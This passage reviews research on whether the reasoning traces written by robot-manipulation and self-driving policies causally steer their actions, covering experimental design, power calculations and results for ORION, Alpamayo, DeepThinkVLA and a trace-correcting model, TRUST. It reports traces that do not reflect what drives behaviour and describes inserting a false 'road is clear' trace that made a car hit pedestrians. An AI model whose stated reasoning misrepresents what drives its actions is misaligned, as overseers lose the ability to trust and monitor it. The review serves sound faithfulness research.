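An edit may also have no effect because the policy can get the same information elsewhere. The best evidence comes from editing instructions. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) replaced the instructions of several VLA policies with empty text. The table gives success rates in per cent on two LIBERO suites: Object, where the scene largely reveals the task, and Goal, where it doesn't.

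| Policy | Object, correct | Object, empty | Goal, correct | Goal, empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100.0 | 96.0 | 98.0 | 12.0 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0 | 70.0 | 97.0 | 0.0 |
| X-VLA | 100.0 | 60.0 | 94.0 | 10.0 |
| π0.5 | 91.0 | 31.6 | 92.6 | 5.8 |

OpenVLA-OFT fails most Goal tasks without language, but a test on Object alone would suggest that it hardly uses language. SmolVLA, a smaller policy, fell from 89.2% to zero on Object when language was removed, so an experimenter can't assume that a policy will manage without language just because the scene makes the task obvious.

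Traces have the same problem, so it helps to test in scenes with several possible goals, or to make the instruction wrong or incomplete so that only the trace identifies the goal. Nguyen and colleagues also warn that a strong visual signal can hide a trace's influence.

A null result also needs a positive control, such as changing the instruction or blanking the camera. If that doesn't change the action, the test could not have detected an effect of the trace. Manalu and colleagues report each effect as a percentage of the change caused by blanking the cameras, which makes policies easier to compare. But losing every camera is a drastic change, so a trace with a small percentage could still determine which lane the car takes.

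### Choosing what to score

Action distance can detect influences too small to change the outcome. An arm might move 3 cm to one side and still grasp a bowl, while in another case a 1 cm shift makes it miss. Task success shows whether the shift affects the outcome, but it may not show what the robot did instead. Trinh and colleagues scored only the original goal, so a robot that went for the newly named object and one that got stuck both counted as failures. Scoring the new goal as well would distinguish between them.

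When a policy's actions are discrete tokens, experimenters can also compare the tokens' probabilities, as the Li Auto study did. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) found that, for a language model trained to repair code, scores from one group of probability-based measures depended strongly on how uncertain the model was about its answer. The scores therefore didn't cleanly measure how much the model relied on its reasoning.

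An open-loop test shows more clearly whether the trace affects the action, because in closed loop, later differences also reflect where earlier actions took the robot. A closed-loop test is still needed to show whether small shifts lead to a failure or the policy corrects them. A sensible order is to test single predictions first, then insert the edited trace at every decision in a full episode.

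Episodes of the same task are not independent, because a policy that struggles with one attempt at a drawer will probably struggle with the next. With N episodes in total, m episodes per task and a correlation of ρ between episodes of the same task, the effective number of observations is about

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With ten tasks, 60 episodes per task and a within-task correlation of 0.2, the 600 episodes are equivalent to about 47 independent ones. Trinh and colleagues therefore treat the task as the unit of analysis. They average each task's episodes under each condition, take the difference between conditions, and calculate intervals by resampling the ten differences. If the trace had no effect, the probability of all ten tasks moving in the predicted direction would be 1/2¹⁰, or about 0.001. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* resamples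 source images for a similar reason.

The experiment also needs enough tasks. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect δ at the usual 5% level, when the effect varies between tasks with standard deviation σ, one needs roughly

n ≈ 7.8 · (σ/δ)²

If σ is 20 percentage points and δ is 10, that comes to about 31 tasks. A ten-task LIBERO suite could reliably detect only effects of about 18 points or more. Trinh and colleagues calculated that one of their planned comparisons had a 39% chance of detecting the expected effect (its statistical power). They dropped the significance test before running the experiment and reported only the size of the difference.

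### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A mug stands on the left of a table and a glass on the right, and the instruction is "Pick up the one for hot drinks." The policy writes, "The mug is for hot drinks. It is on the left. Move left." After one action chunk, the experimenter records the gripper's position relative to the centre of the table's near edge.

| Trace | Right of centre (cm) | Forward (cm) | Distance from original (cm) | Movement to the right (cm) |
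|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −6.0 | 8.0 | | |
| Own trace put back | −6.0 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Paraphrase | −5.7 | 8.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Shuffled words | −5.2 | 7.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Filler | −4.8 | 7.1 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Deletion | −4.0 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| "Left" changed to "right" | −1.0 | 8.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The own-trace control shows no problem. The inversion has a total effect of 5.0 cm and a content effect of 3.5 cm, or 4.5 cm if the paraphrase effect is subtracted instead. The directed movement is +5.0 cm. If the gripper had followed the new text completely, it would have moved 12 cm, from 6 cm left of centre to 6 cm right, so the image probably still biases the gripper towards the mug.

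One scene is weak evidence, so the experimenter repeats the test on 20 tasks. The directed movement averages 4.1 cm, with a standard deviation of 5.0 cm between tasks, which gives a 95% interval from 1.8 to 6.4 cm. With the same average and spread but only five tasks, the interval would run from −2.1 to 10.3 cm and the result would be inconclusive.

The experimenter then runs full episodes with a correct or wrong instruction and the trace that the policy writes for either one. These are the success rates at the original task:

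| | Correct trace | Wrong trace |
|---|---|---|
| Correct instruction | 90% | 70% |
| Wrong instruction | 50% | 10% |

The instruction's total effect is 80 points. The correct trace adds 40 points, half of the total, when the wrong instruction is held fixed, but only 20 points, a quarter of the total, when the correct instruction is held fixed. The trace clearly matters, but its share of the total effect depends on which instruction is held fixed.

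In this example, the claim about the mug's location is causal, though the image also influences the movement. Other patterns would lead to different verdicts:

| Pattern of results | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Putting the policy's own trace back moves the action | Fix the procedure before drawing any conclusion |
| No edit moves the action, and neither does changing the instruction or image | The test can't detect an effect |
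| No edit moves the action, but changing the instruction or image does | Decorative in these scenes; repeat where only the trace identifies the goal |
| Deletion and filler move the action, but an inversion does no more than a paraphrase | The policy needs text but not this content; decorative |
| An inversion moves the action more than a paraphrase, but not in the implied direction | Sensitive to content, but not causal by the definition used here |
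| An inversion moves the action in the implied direction | Causal for that claim |
| An inversion works only when the instruction or image leaves the goal open | Causal in ambiguous scenes |
| The interval includes both zero and effects large enough to matter | Undecided; add tasks |

### Weaker evidence, from most to least informative

Researchers can't always replace a trace, and many papers rely on other evidence. Activation patching is the most informative alternative because, like replacing a trace, it tests the effect of a change, in this case to the model's activations. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane used good controls. Patching the relevant step produced the predicted answer in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% for a random position, and patching after the answer never changed it.

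Patching shows only that the copied activations can drive an action. Learning what they represent may take further experiments. Grant and colleagues recorded activations from π0.5 during one task and inserted them while it attempted another. In simulation, the policy followed the recorded task's movements 99.6% of the time. The team then ran a test on a real arm, with the recorded task's object moved by 10 to 15 cm. The arm went to the old position in all 50 trials, so the activations contained a place to reach for rather than a general idea of the task. The result can also depend on the measure. When the team patched GR00T N1.5 in the same way, the inserted activations appeared to control the movement in 57.0% of cases judged by action commands, but in only 6.7% judged by the gripper's velocity.

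Rates of agreement between trace and action are easier to collect, but they need to be compared with the agreement expected by chance. If 90% of a car's traces call for continuing and the car continues 90% of the time, the two will agree 82% of the time even if they are unrelated. Even when agreement is high, a policy may depend less on the trace's content than on its presence. AutoVLA turned the way its trace indicated in 187 of 202 scenes, but Manalu and colleagues found that deleting the trace's text changed the path more than altering its meaning did.

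When another model judges whether the trace and action are consistent, its errors add uncertainty. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) reports a faithfulness score for language models that ranges from 69.7% to 82.6% depending on how strict the classifier is. It recommends using at least two classifiers and publishing the judge's full prompt. Nguyen and colleagues had three models vote on each label, then checked 200 samples against human judgements and found near-perfect agreement. Their labels are therefore trustworthy, but they measure only whether the trace and action are consistent, not whether the trace changes the action.

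Probes are weaker evidence because they can detect information that the policy never uses. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict something from a network's activations. In Grant and colleagues' study, probes identified the type of instruction with over 99% accuracy in every policy that takes language. Yet OpenVLA-OFT did almost as well on LIBERO-Object without an instruction as with one, and when the team told π0.5 not to do a task, it still did the task in 29 of 30 attempts.

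An earlier abstract of the study, based on fewer policies, concluded that the language pathway is "read but not used". The current version limits that conclusion to scenes that reveal the goal. It also reports that, with no instruction given, editing the activations at the instruction's position restored the right goal in four of five policies. Information at that position can therefore control behaviour, but a probe can't show when it does.

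Attention weights are the least informative, since a policy can attend strongly to text it barely uses, as π0.5 did. An edit can also change the weights. Kang and colleagues found that fixing the attention pattern in advance could change which pathway their language model used, so weights from an edited run may not describe an unedited run.

*Embodied Interpretability* covers regions of the camera image to estimate how much each one influences the predicted action, rather than measuring attention. Policies that relied more on irrelevant regions were less successful in new environments.

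## What intervention shows about driving policies

A policy's traces can closely match its driving without influencing it. Nguyen and colleagues, at Uber AV Labs, measured agreement and causal influence in three driving policies. Of the three, ORION's traces matched its speed best, but their meaning had no visible effect on its path. Alpamayo 1.5's traces matched less often, yet when the team replaced them, the car braked or sped up as the new text implied.

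### How a trace reaches the path

At every step, ORION's language model answers three questions: what the scene looks like, which objects matter, and what the car should do. It then processes the image and its three answers together, and a planner turns the resulting internal state into a path. Nguyen and colleagues replaced the answers that make up the trace with their own text before the model processed that text with the image.

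Alpamayo's trace is a single sentence that links a decision to its cause, such as slowing down because a light is red. A separate network, the action expert, refines random noise into accelerations and curvatures, which define the car's path. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that each layer of the expert can use what the matching layer of the language model has stored about the images, the prompt, the car's recent motion and the trace. The images come before the trace in the sequence, so replacing the trace doesn't change what the model has stored about them.

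Both designs therefore have a trace route and a direct route from the image. The own-trace control worked for both, except that ORION's path shifted by up to 2 mm, probably because of rounding on the graphics card. Nguyen and colleagues then measured far larger effects.

### Measuring agreement

The team built test scenes in the CARLA simulator with clear weather, no other traffic and one thing to react to: a pedestrian, a stopped car, a traffic light or a stop sign. In some scenes the policy shouldn't stop, such as when a car is parked in the next lane. Each policy drove every scene three times.

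The agreement score compares the speed change in the trace with the speed the policy aims for. Either can be ambiguous. For instance, "maintain speed" at 2 m/s on a clear road probably means building up speed. The team therefore mapped both the trace and the action to sets of acceptable labels (accelerate, maintain, decelerate) and counted agreement whenever the sets overlapped. They averaged the result over each metre of road so that a long wait at a red light wouldn't dominate. ORION scored between 74% and 100% in every scene and at every distance. The table shows agreement in per cent at 10 to 20 m from the target.

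| Scene | ORION | Alpamayo R1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in the lane | 82 | 100 | 99 |
| Pedestrian crossing | 94 | 59 | 56 |
| Stopped car in the lane | 92 | 64 | 13 |
| Stopped car in the next lane | 100 | 50 | 82 |
| Red light | 83 | 84 | 67 |
| Green light | 84 | 86 | 55 |
| Stop sign | 74 | 92 | 100 |

Nguyen and colleagues attribute Alpamayo's low scores near obstacles to timing, because its traces still call for slowing down when the car is already crawling. If the car is approaching a stopped vehicle at 1.5 m/s with a target speed of 1.55 m/s, and the trace calls for stopping, that counts as disagreement, even if an earlier trace made the car slow down.

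The scoring threshold may also affect the results. At speeds of 2 to 4 m/s, the two Alpamayo policies' actions counted as "maintain" in all but one of about 4,500 measurements, whatever the trace called for. At these speeds, a change in speed has to exceed 10% of the current speed to count as anything else. If the target speed applies to the next tenth of a second, the car would have to brake at 2 to 4 m/s² to count as decelerating. ORION drives through a different controller, so its scores may not be comparable with Alpamayo's.

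### ORION responded to the text but not to its meaning

The team took a trace that ORION had written, and that had made it brake, and inserted it at every step of a run on an empty city street. The distance ORION planned to cover in the next three seconds fell by 0.437 m on average. Shuffling the trace's words left the effect almost unchanged, at 0.429 m. The team then replaced the whole trace with the word "depicts", which appears in all of ORION's traces on this street, repeated to the same length. The planned distance fell by 0.846 m, nearly twice as much as with the original trace.

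In the original braking trace, the road was clear and the advice was to maintain speed, so the shorter path contradicted the trace even before it was shuffled.

The next table gives the results over nine runs, so its first figures differ slightly from those above. The last column comes from three closed-loop runs with the same text inserted throughout.

| Text inserted | Change in planned travel over 3 s (m) | Average speed in closed loop (m/s) |
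|---|---|---|
| ORION's own trace | 0.000 | 6.45 |
| The braking trace | −0.426 | 5.43 |
| The braking trace, shuffled | −0.417 | 5.41 |
| Stop for a pedestrian | +0.187 | 8.17 |
| Stop for a red light | +0.220 | 8.18 |
| Accelerate | +0.172 | 6.35 |
| "Depicts", 3 times per answer | +0.232 | 8.18 |
| "Depicts", 100 times per answer | −1.220 | 4.17 |
| "Depicts", 150 times per answer | −3.716 | 3.53 |

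ORION drove faster with text telling it to stop for a pedestrian than with text telling it to accelerate. Every token changes the internal state that the planner uses to generate the path, so text can change the path through associations unrelated to the text's meaning. For example, if long descriptions went with slow traffic in ORION's training data, a long trace would shorten the path whatever its content. This is only a guess, and Nguyen and colleagues say the learned patterns look arbitrary without access to the training data.

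Nguyen and colleagues conclude that ORION's agreement is high because its trace and its path both respond to the same image.

The experiment doesn't rule out every effect of meaning. The pedestrian text is about half as long as the braking trace, and length clearly affects ORION, so the difference in length could hide a weak response to "stop". On a second, suburban route, shuffling also reduced the braking trace's effect, from 0.310 to 0.240 m. But any response to the instructions was too weak to steer the car. Manalu and colleagues reached a similar result with real street images. When they rewrote ORION's stated decision to call for a different action, the path moved no more than it did after a paraphrase.

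### Alpamayo 1.5 braked when the text called for it

The same kind of test gave a very different result for Alpamayo 1.5. The team inserted one-sentence traces with an instruction to stop for a pedestrian, stop for a stationary car, or accelerate because the road was clear. The road was empty each time. The closed-loop column includes 95% intervals.

| Text inserted | Planned travel over 2 s, city (m) | Planned travel over 2 s, suburb (m) | Distance driven after 5.9 s, city (m) |
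|---|---|---|---|
| Its own trace | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.6 (−1.2 to 0.0) |
| Accelerate | +0.083 | +0.233 | +0.2 (−0.6 to 1.1) |
| Stop for a pedestrian | −0.346 | −0.334 | −14.9 (−21.9 to −7.9) |
| Stop for a car | −0.391 | −0.328 | −20.1 (−23.0 to −17.1) |

On the city street, Cohen's d (the average change divided by its standard deviation) was about −1.0 for both stopping texts and +0.6 for the acceleration text. All three texts are 13 to 15 words long, so length can't explain why they moved the path in opposite directions. By the definition used here, the trace is causal for speed.

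It's less clear which part of the sentence causes the effect. Both stopping texts begin with "Stop" and differ only in the obstacle they name, and their effects are similar. The policy might be following the command and ignoring the reason. Testing a sentence that reports a car blocking the lane but calls for acceleration would help separate the effect of the command from that of the reason.

A 0.39 m difference in planned travel grew into a 20.1 m difference in actual travel because the effect accumulates. In the open-loop test, the car's speed and recent motion come from an ordinary run, so each inserted trace competes with a history of steady driving. In closed loop, the car has already slowed when the next trace arrives, so it plans its next path from a lower speed. In the city, the acceleration text made no clear difference in closed loop, perhaps because nothing was impeding the car.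 On the suburban route, where Alpamayo 1.5 kept getting stuck behind imaginary obstacles, the same text got it moving.

### Whether reinforcement learning made the difference

Alpamayo R1, the earlier version, responded in the same directions but more weakly. The acceleration text lengthened its planned travel by 5 cm, and the pedestrian and car texts shortened it by 4 and 7 cm. Nguyen and colleagues describe these effects as three to five times weaker than those in Alpamayo 1.5, but by their own averages they are about 1.6 times weaker for acceleration, 8 times for the pedestrian and 6 times for the car. R1's Cohen's d values look as large as Alpamayo 1.5's only because the team calculated them from run averages, which vary less than single steps.

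The paper credits reinforcement learning that rewarded Alpamayo 1.5 for acting in line with its traces. That is plausible, but the paper also reports that 1.5 has a stronger vision-language model and more training data, either of which could have contributed. Manalu and colleagues, however, state that the two versions differ only in their later training, with reinforcement learning added for 1.5. If they are right, the case for reinforcement learning is much stronger. Testing one model immediately before and after that stage would show whether reinforcement learning was responsible.

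*Lost in Fog* (2026) disturbed R1's sensor inputs in eight ways and found that the path moved by 21.8 m on average when the trace changed and by 4.1 m when it didn't. A changed trace may therefore be a useful warning sign. But this is another correlation with a common cause, because a severe disturbance can alter the trace and the path separately. Replacing R1's trace while leaving the image alone changed its planned travel by only a few centimetres.

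### When the trace wrongly reports a clear road

When a trace affects how a car drives, a false trace can also cause an accident. Nguyen and colleagues put real obstacles on the road and continuously inserted a trace into Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning in which the road was clear and the car should accelerate. The car stopped every time when the model used its own traces.

| Obstacle | Crashes with the false trace |
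|---|---|
| Pedestrian near the kerb | 4 of 4 |
| Pedestrian in the middle of the lane | 3 of 4 |
| Stopped car filling the lane | 0 of 4 |

The direct route from the image was enough to stop the vehicle for a stopped car ahead, despite the reasoning trace, but usually not for a pedestrian. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that visual salience (how strongly something stands out in the image) limits the trace's influence.

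The difference between the car and the kerbside pedestrian is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between the two pedestrian positions amounts to a single crash. The paper also didn't measure salience separately from the type of obstacle. For example, Alpamayo may respond more reliably to cars because its training data contained more of them. Varying the size, distance and contrast of one kind of obstacle would test the salience explanation properly.

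The danger depends on how often the policy produces a false trace by itself. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, checked 150 of Alpamayo 1.5's traces in simulated scenes reconstructed from real drives. Of these, 43 relied on something the images didn't support, such as a vehicle ahead that was actually in the next lane. The sample deliberately covers many kinds of manoeuvre, so the rate in everyday driving may be lower.

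ORION doesn't act on what its traces mean, so such errors don't affect its driving, but its traces also can't be used to explain that driving. Alpamayo 1.5's traces are more informative, but they are also more dangerous when wrong.

### Alpamayo on real driving footage

CARLA's images differ from the real footage that Alpamayo was trained on. Nguyen and colleagues expect this to weaken the direct route and give the text more influence than usual, so they treat their effect sizes as upper bounds but expect the directions of the effects to hold. ORION was trained on CARLA data, so this caveat doesn't apply to it.

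Manalu and colleagues provide a partial check by editing traces on 349 real driving events in the format that Alpamayo normally receives. The table shows how much further the edits moved the path, on average, than a paraphrase did, as a percentage of the movement caused by blanking the cameras. AutoVLA's figures are for the same events, while ORION's come from 799 scenes in another dataset.

| Change to the trace | ORION | AutoVLA | Alpamayo R1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
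|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete it | 7 | 26 | 7 | 0 |
| Replace it with filler | 8 | 17 | 1 | 3 |
| Insert a decision from another scene | 1 | 4 | 2 | 14 |
| Rewrite the decision | −1 | 10 | 15 | 19 |
| Negate the decision | 4 | 1 | 3 | 18 |

Alpamayo 1.5 was the only policy that responded substantially to all three changes of content, so its sensitivity isn't just a product of the simulator. R1 responded strongly to only one. The images still influenced both policies far more. Nobody has run the same test on the same policy in both settings, so it's unknown how much CARLA exaggerates this sensitivity.

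These distances also don't show whether the path moved in the right direction. Manalu and colleagues checked direction only in unedited runs. In those runs, Alpamayo 1.5's path ended on the side given in its trace in 71 of 155 scenes, no better than guessing. AutoVLA's path did so in 66 of 74.

The road's shape may explain part of this result. On a left-hand bend, a car that nudges right around a parked lorry still ends up well to the left of where it started. Yu and colleagues had this problem with their automatic check for mismatches, and the check improved when they gave it the path's position relative to the lane. Their annotators judged that the path carried out the stated manoeuvre in 74 of the 100 traces they considered reliable.

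Some mismatches are real, however. Manalu and colleagues edited the camera images to remove the object a trace had cited, then reran the policy. The new traces consistently no longer mentioned the object, but the path didn't always follow the new reasoning. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5's trace switched from nudging right to nudging left while its path stayed about the same. The evidence that its traces are causal is therefore much stronger for speed than for steering.

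### When removing the trace changes nothing

Manalu and colleagues point out that comparing separately trained models can't show whether any one of them acts on what it writes. This limitation applies to *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), one of several studies that conclude driving policies don't need their traces because removing them makes little difference. It trained driving models with and without reasoning and found only minor changes in planning scores, but scores fell sharply when it removed information about the car's motion and route.

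Their results for Alpamayo 1.5 show that deleting the reasoning trace can hide its influence, which becomes visible only when the trace disagrees with the image. Deleting the trace moved the path no more than paraphrasing it did, while substituting a trace with a different decision moved the path by up to 19% of the camera effect.

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) took a scene in which the car accelerates through a green light and gave Alpamayo 1.5 five contradictory traces, including an emergency stop, a left turn and a right turn. The paths hardly differed, even with the images and the car's recent motion hidden. OpenREAD, another driving policy, produced visibly different paths once the images were hidden, which fits the idea that a strong visual signal can mask the effect of text.

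This is weak evidence against the other two studies of Alpamayo 1.5, because it covers one scene and the team judged the paths by eye. It's also odd that five opposite instructions made no difference when the policy had almost nothing else to go on. The inserted text may never have reached the action expert, and Chembu and colleagues describe no control that would rule this out.

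## Conflicting results on one manipulation policy

Results on DeepThinkVLA, a robot-arm policy, conflict even more than those on Alpamayo 1.5. Trinh and colleagues swapped the object names in its reasoning traces, and success on one set of tasks fell by 21 percentage points. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Stanford researchers replaced the traces with gibberish, and success didn't fall at all. The two teams edited different claims and used different tasks, which probably explains much of the conflict, but some of it remains unexplained.

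### How DeepThinkVLA generates text and actions

*DeepThinkVLA* starts from the weights of π0-FAST. After writing its trace, the policy adds 70 blank positions, one for each of seven arm and gripper values at each of ten time steps, and fills them all in a single pass. Every position can use the image, the instruction, the finished trace and the other positions, so the image can affect the action without going through the trace.

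Other models wrote the training traces. A large vision-language model described the frames in which the gripper opened or closed, giving a location for each relevant object and the next subgoal. A smaller model, trained on these descriptions, labelled the frames in between. This produced 273,465 labelled frames for LIBERO.

After supervised training on the traces, the policy practises in simulation. It attempts each task several times, and each attempt earns a reward R for success plus a small bonus for a correctly formatted trace. In a group of G attempts, attempt i gets the score

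(Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, R_G)) / std(R₁, …, R_G)

Reinforcement learning then makes every token from an above-average attempt more likely and every token from a below-average one less likely, treating text and action tokens alike.

The reward doesn't depend on whether the trace is true. An attempt can succeed with a wrong trace, and training then reinforces both the wrong text and the actions that went against it. This stage could therefore strengthen or weaken the link between trace and action.

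The team argues that reasoning helps a policy only if the policy decodes text and actions with different methods and training ties the reasoning trace to task success. They later limit the training condition to cases where the robot has to carry out a plan with unfamiliar movements. They expect the trace to matter little when the image is enough to choose a good action.

### Whether reinforcement learning made the traces matter

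To test the second condition, the team restricted the robot's joints so that it had to reach the same goals by different movements. They ran the policy with either its traces or placeholders in their place ("masked"). The table shows success rates in per cent.

| Version | Normal joints, own trace | Restricted joints, own trace | Restricted joints, masked trace | Loss from masking (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
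| Supervised training only | 96.8 | 64.8 | 60.5 | 4.3 |
| With reinforcement learning | 97.0 | 72.6 | 68.8 | 3.8 |

The team calls the supervised policy's traces "fake reasoning" because the restriction reduced that policy's success about as much as it did for π0-FAST, which doesn't reason. They conclude that reinforcement learning made the traces relevant to the action, since masking the traces lowered the final policy's success.

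Their own figures don't support that contrast. Masking lowered success slightly more for the supervised policy than for the final one, so the supervised policy's traces were no more decorative than the final policy's. Reinforcement learning raised success under the restriction by 7.8 points with traces and 8.3 points without them, which suggests that it mostly improved how the policy moves. Reinforcement learning also made almost no difference on LIBERO-Plus, where the two versions scored 79.0% and 79.1%.

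Another comparison separates the effect of training on traces from the effect of writing them. On standard LIBERO, a version that never trained on traces reached 93.8% success after reinforcement learning, and the full policy reached 97.0%. With its traces masked, the full policy still reached 96.5%. Most of the 3.2-point advantage therefore came from training on traces, as in Chen and colleagues' simulated experiments.

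### Swapping object names in the instruction and the trace

Trinh and colleagues ran a more direct causal test on the ten tasks of LIBERO-Goal. They replaced each object name with another from a fixed list, so "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". They made this edit in the trace, the instruction or both, and ran 600 episodes under each condition.

| Instruction | Trace | Success (%) |
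|---|---|---|
| Intact | The policy's own | 97.3 |
| Intact | The policy's own, with names swapped | 76.5 |
| Names swapped | The policy's own, written from the swapped instruction | 11.5 |
| Names swapped | The trace it writes from the intact instruction | 59.3 |

The last two rows use the same wrong instruction. Restoring the correct trace raised success by 47.8 points (95% interval 31.7 to 63.8). Across the ten tasks, the gain ranged from 10.0 points for putting a wine bottle on a rack to 86.7 for turning on the stove. All ten goals are possible in the same scene, so with a wrong instruction, only the trace identified the right one. The policy's actions moved towards the goal in the restored trace, which shows that the trace causally influenced the choice of goal in this setting.

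However, the team had expected a much fuller recovery. Before running the last condition, they registered a prediction that success would be only 5 to 15 points below the 97.3% achieved with both texts intact, but it was 38.0 points below. By rules they had fixed in advance, this falsified their hypothesis that the trace, not the instruction, tells the policy which object to act on. They had also expected a wrong instruction with a correct trace to do less harm than a correct instruction with a wrong trace, but it reduced success by 38.0 points, compared with 20.8.

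Apart from any effect of the conflict between the two texts, the instruction probably has its own influence on the action.

#### The ten tasks and the insertion procedure

The 20.8-point drop from corrupting the trace is the best figure to compare with other studies, because the instruction was correct. Trinh and colleagues report no interval, but their results for individual tasks imply one of roughly 11 to 31 points if the ten tasks are treated as a random sample of similar ones. The drop was 40 points for turning on the stove, whereas the policy did slightly better with the corrupted trace at putting a bowl on top of the cabinet.

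The sample of swapped instructions is even smaller than the number of episodes suggests. The team drew one swap per task for each of three random seeds, so the last two rows of the table use at most 30 different wrong instructions. Some of these may have been much more misleading than others.

In the two conditions with an inserted trace, the faulty insertion procedure doubled the markers around it. The extra markers carry no information about the goal, so they can't explain why success rose when the correct trace replaced the wrong one. They could, however, have contributed to the 20.8-point drop in success, because that comparison is between an inserted trace and one the policy generated normally. The markers don't always seem to do harm, since the policy succeeded in 98.3% of episodes on the bowl-and-cabinet task despite them.

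#### What the robot did instead

Trinh and colleagues looked at five episodes in which the robot was told to turn on the stove and an object name in its trace was swapped. In two, the new name was cream cheese, which was in the scene, and the robot acted on it and failed. In the other three, the new name was a basket, a moka pot or milk, none of which was in the scene, and the robot turned on the stove as instructed.

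Five episodes of one task are weak evidence. But if the pattern holds, the average drop in performance understates how strongly a plausible wrong name can redirect the robot, since most of the replacement names referred to objects that weren't in the scene.

#### Which of seven corruptions mattered

Before this experiment, the team had tried seven kinds of corruption on all 40 tasks in the four LIBERO suites, described in a March 2026 version of the paper. They swapped names, shuffled sentences, reversed direction words, added padding, and replaced tokens at random, either throughout or in increasing proportions. They also had a language model, Llama 3.1, write plausible but wrong traces.

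Swapping object names did the most damage. *When Reasoning Helps Action* summarises the March version as finding that the policy was sensitive to object names but not to the order of the reasoning, spatial terms or the coherence of individual tokens. Surprisingly, this mechanical swap did more harm than traces rewritten by a language model to mislead the robot. Perhaps the rewritten traces often still named the right object.

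### Correcting the traces did not raise success

The Stanford team wanted to know whether fixing a policy's wrong traces would make it more successful. They built TRUST, a separate model that estimates, from the camera images and the trace so far, whether the finished trace will be correct. For DeepThinkVLA, they trained it on 47,298 traces that Claude Opus 5 had judged correct or incorrect. When the estimate is low, TRUST changes the probabilities of the ten most likely next tokens:

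p′(w) ∝ p(w) · exp(β(g(w) − ḡ))

Here p(w) is the policy's own probability for token w, and g(w) is TRUST's estimate of the log-odds that the trace will be correct if w comes next. ḡ is the average of g over the ten tokens, and β sets the strength of the correction. The policy's weights stay the same.

TRUST greatly improved the accuracy of two kinds of claim, as judged by Claude. The table shows the percentage of correct claims.

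| Claim | Without TRUST | With TRUST |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the gripper is holding something | 69.3 | 90.2 |
| What to do next | 68.8 | 85.9 |
| Where things are | 82.2 | 82.9 |
| Which object is which | 94.4 | 93.1 |

Over 1,509 episodes of LIBERO-Plus, the policy succeeded 78.9% of the time without TRUST and 78.3% with it. TRUST's corrections changed the outcome of almost a tenth of the episodes, turning 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures. These counts give a 95% interval of about −2.2 to +1.0 points for the change in success rate, so a large average benefit is very unlikely.

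#### Replacing whole traces

The team then replaced DeepThinkVLA's traces in 100 episodes. Some replacements reversed one kind of claim, for example by changing "is now holding" to "is now not holding". The intervals in the table are for the change from the original trace.

| Trace | Success (%) | Change (pp) | 95% interval (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86 | | |
| True description of the scene | 89 | +3 | −2 to 8 |
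| Grasp claims reversed | 87 | +1 | −4 to 6 |
| Object names changed | 87 | +1 | −5 to 7 |
| Spatial claims reversed | 88 | +2 | −3 to 8 |
| Next action reversed | 91 | +5 | 0 to 10 |
| Gibberish | 90 | +4 | −1 to 9 |
| None | 91 | +5 | 0 to 10 |

The policy did no better with a true trace than with gibberish. Every replacement scored above the original, but all seven comparisons share a baseline of 14 failures, so a few unlucky episodes in that baseline would make every replacement look better. The team interprets the results as ruling out effects larger than about 10 points in either direction.

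The edits changed the gripper command in between 18.6% and 26.7% of action chunks, compared with the original run. But deleting the trace changed the command about as often as supplying a true one, and no edit measurably changed how far the gripper moved towards the target. The team reports no control using the policy's own trace.

#### Stated intentions and gripper movements

In normal runs, 81% of DeepThinkVLA's traces included an intention to grasp or release something. During the next ten actions, the gripper moved as intended in 9.0% of these cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9%, and moved by no more than 2 mm in the remaining 76.1%.

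The 9.0% figure probably understates the trace's relevance. A trace that ends with "pick up the bowl" may be correct while the arm is still travelling and the gripper should stay open. Ten actions are a small part of an episode that can last 300 steps or more. It is harder to explain why, when a trace called for release, the gripper closed in 23.7% of cases and opened in only 8.7%.

TRUST raised the share of intentions that the gripper followed to 14.0%, but the gripper moved about as often as before, in 24.4% of cases compared with 23.9%. The corrected traces may just have described more accurately what the robot was going to do anyway.

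### The same method reduced collisions in driving

TRUST had more effect on Alpamayo 1.5, whose speed also changes when its traces are replaced. The share of traces that Claude judged correct rose from 75.9% to 90.0%. When GPT-5.6 Sol judged a sample of 100 scenes instead, the share rose from 67.8% to 79.5%, so the improvement doesn't depend on one judge.

The team ran the policy on 888 simulated drives and separately analysed the 300 on which the unmodified policy had strayed more than 30 m from the reference path. On these difficult drives, TRUST cut the collision rate from 15.33% to 10.67% (46 collisions to 32). The traces contained more than twice as many statements about braking, and the total speed lost after such statements almost tripled.

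Over all 888 drives, the collision rate fell much less, from 16.22% (144 collisions) to 15.32% (136), which means collisions on the 588 easier drives rose from 98 to 104. The team also chose the hard drives by how badly the unmodified policy had done on them. A policy often does better when it reruns its worst cases, so chance may explain some of the gain there.

The team also tested a simpler method, which generates four complete traces and uses the one TRUST rates highest. This raised the share of correct traces to 85.9% but left the collision rate on the hard drives at 15.33%. The comparison makes it less likely that TRUST's result was only luck, but it shows that more accurate traces don't necessarily prevent collisions.

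### What each LIBERO suite needs from language

Trinh and colleagues' results depend heavily on the suite. The next table shows the drop in performance, in percentage points, from their name swaps and from two tests in *DeepThinkVLA*. Trinh and colleagues measured the effect of the name swaps before the main experiment, with the instruction intact.

| Suite | What the image leaves open | Names swapped | Random text | Trace masked |
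|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Which of ten goals to pursue | 19.3 | 36.6 | 1.0 |
| Spatial | Which of two identical bowls to move | 6.2 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| Long | Very little, since eight of nine scenes have only one task | 4.7 | 6.4 | 0.8 |
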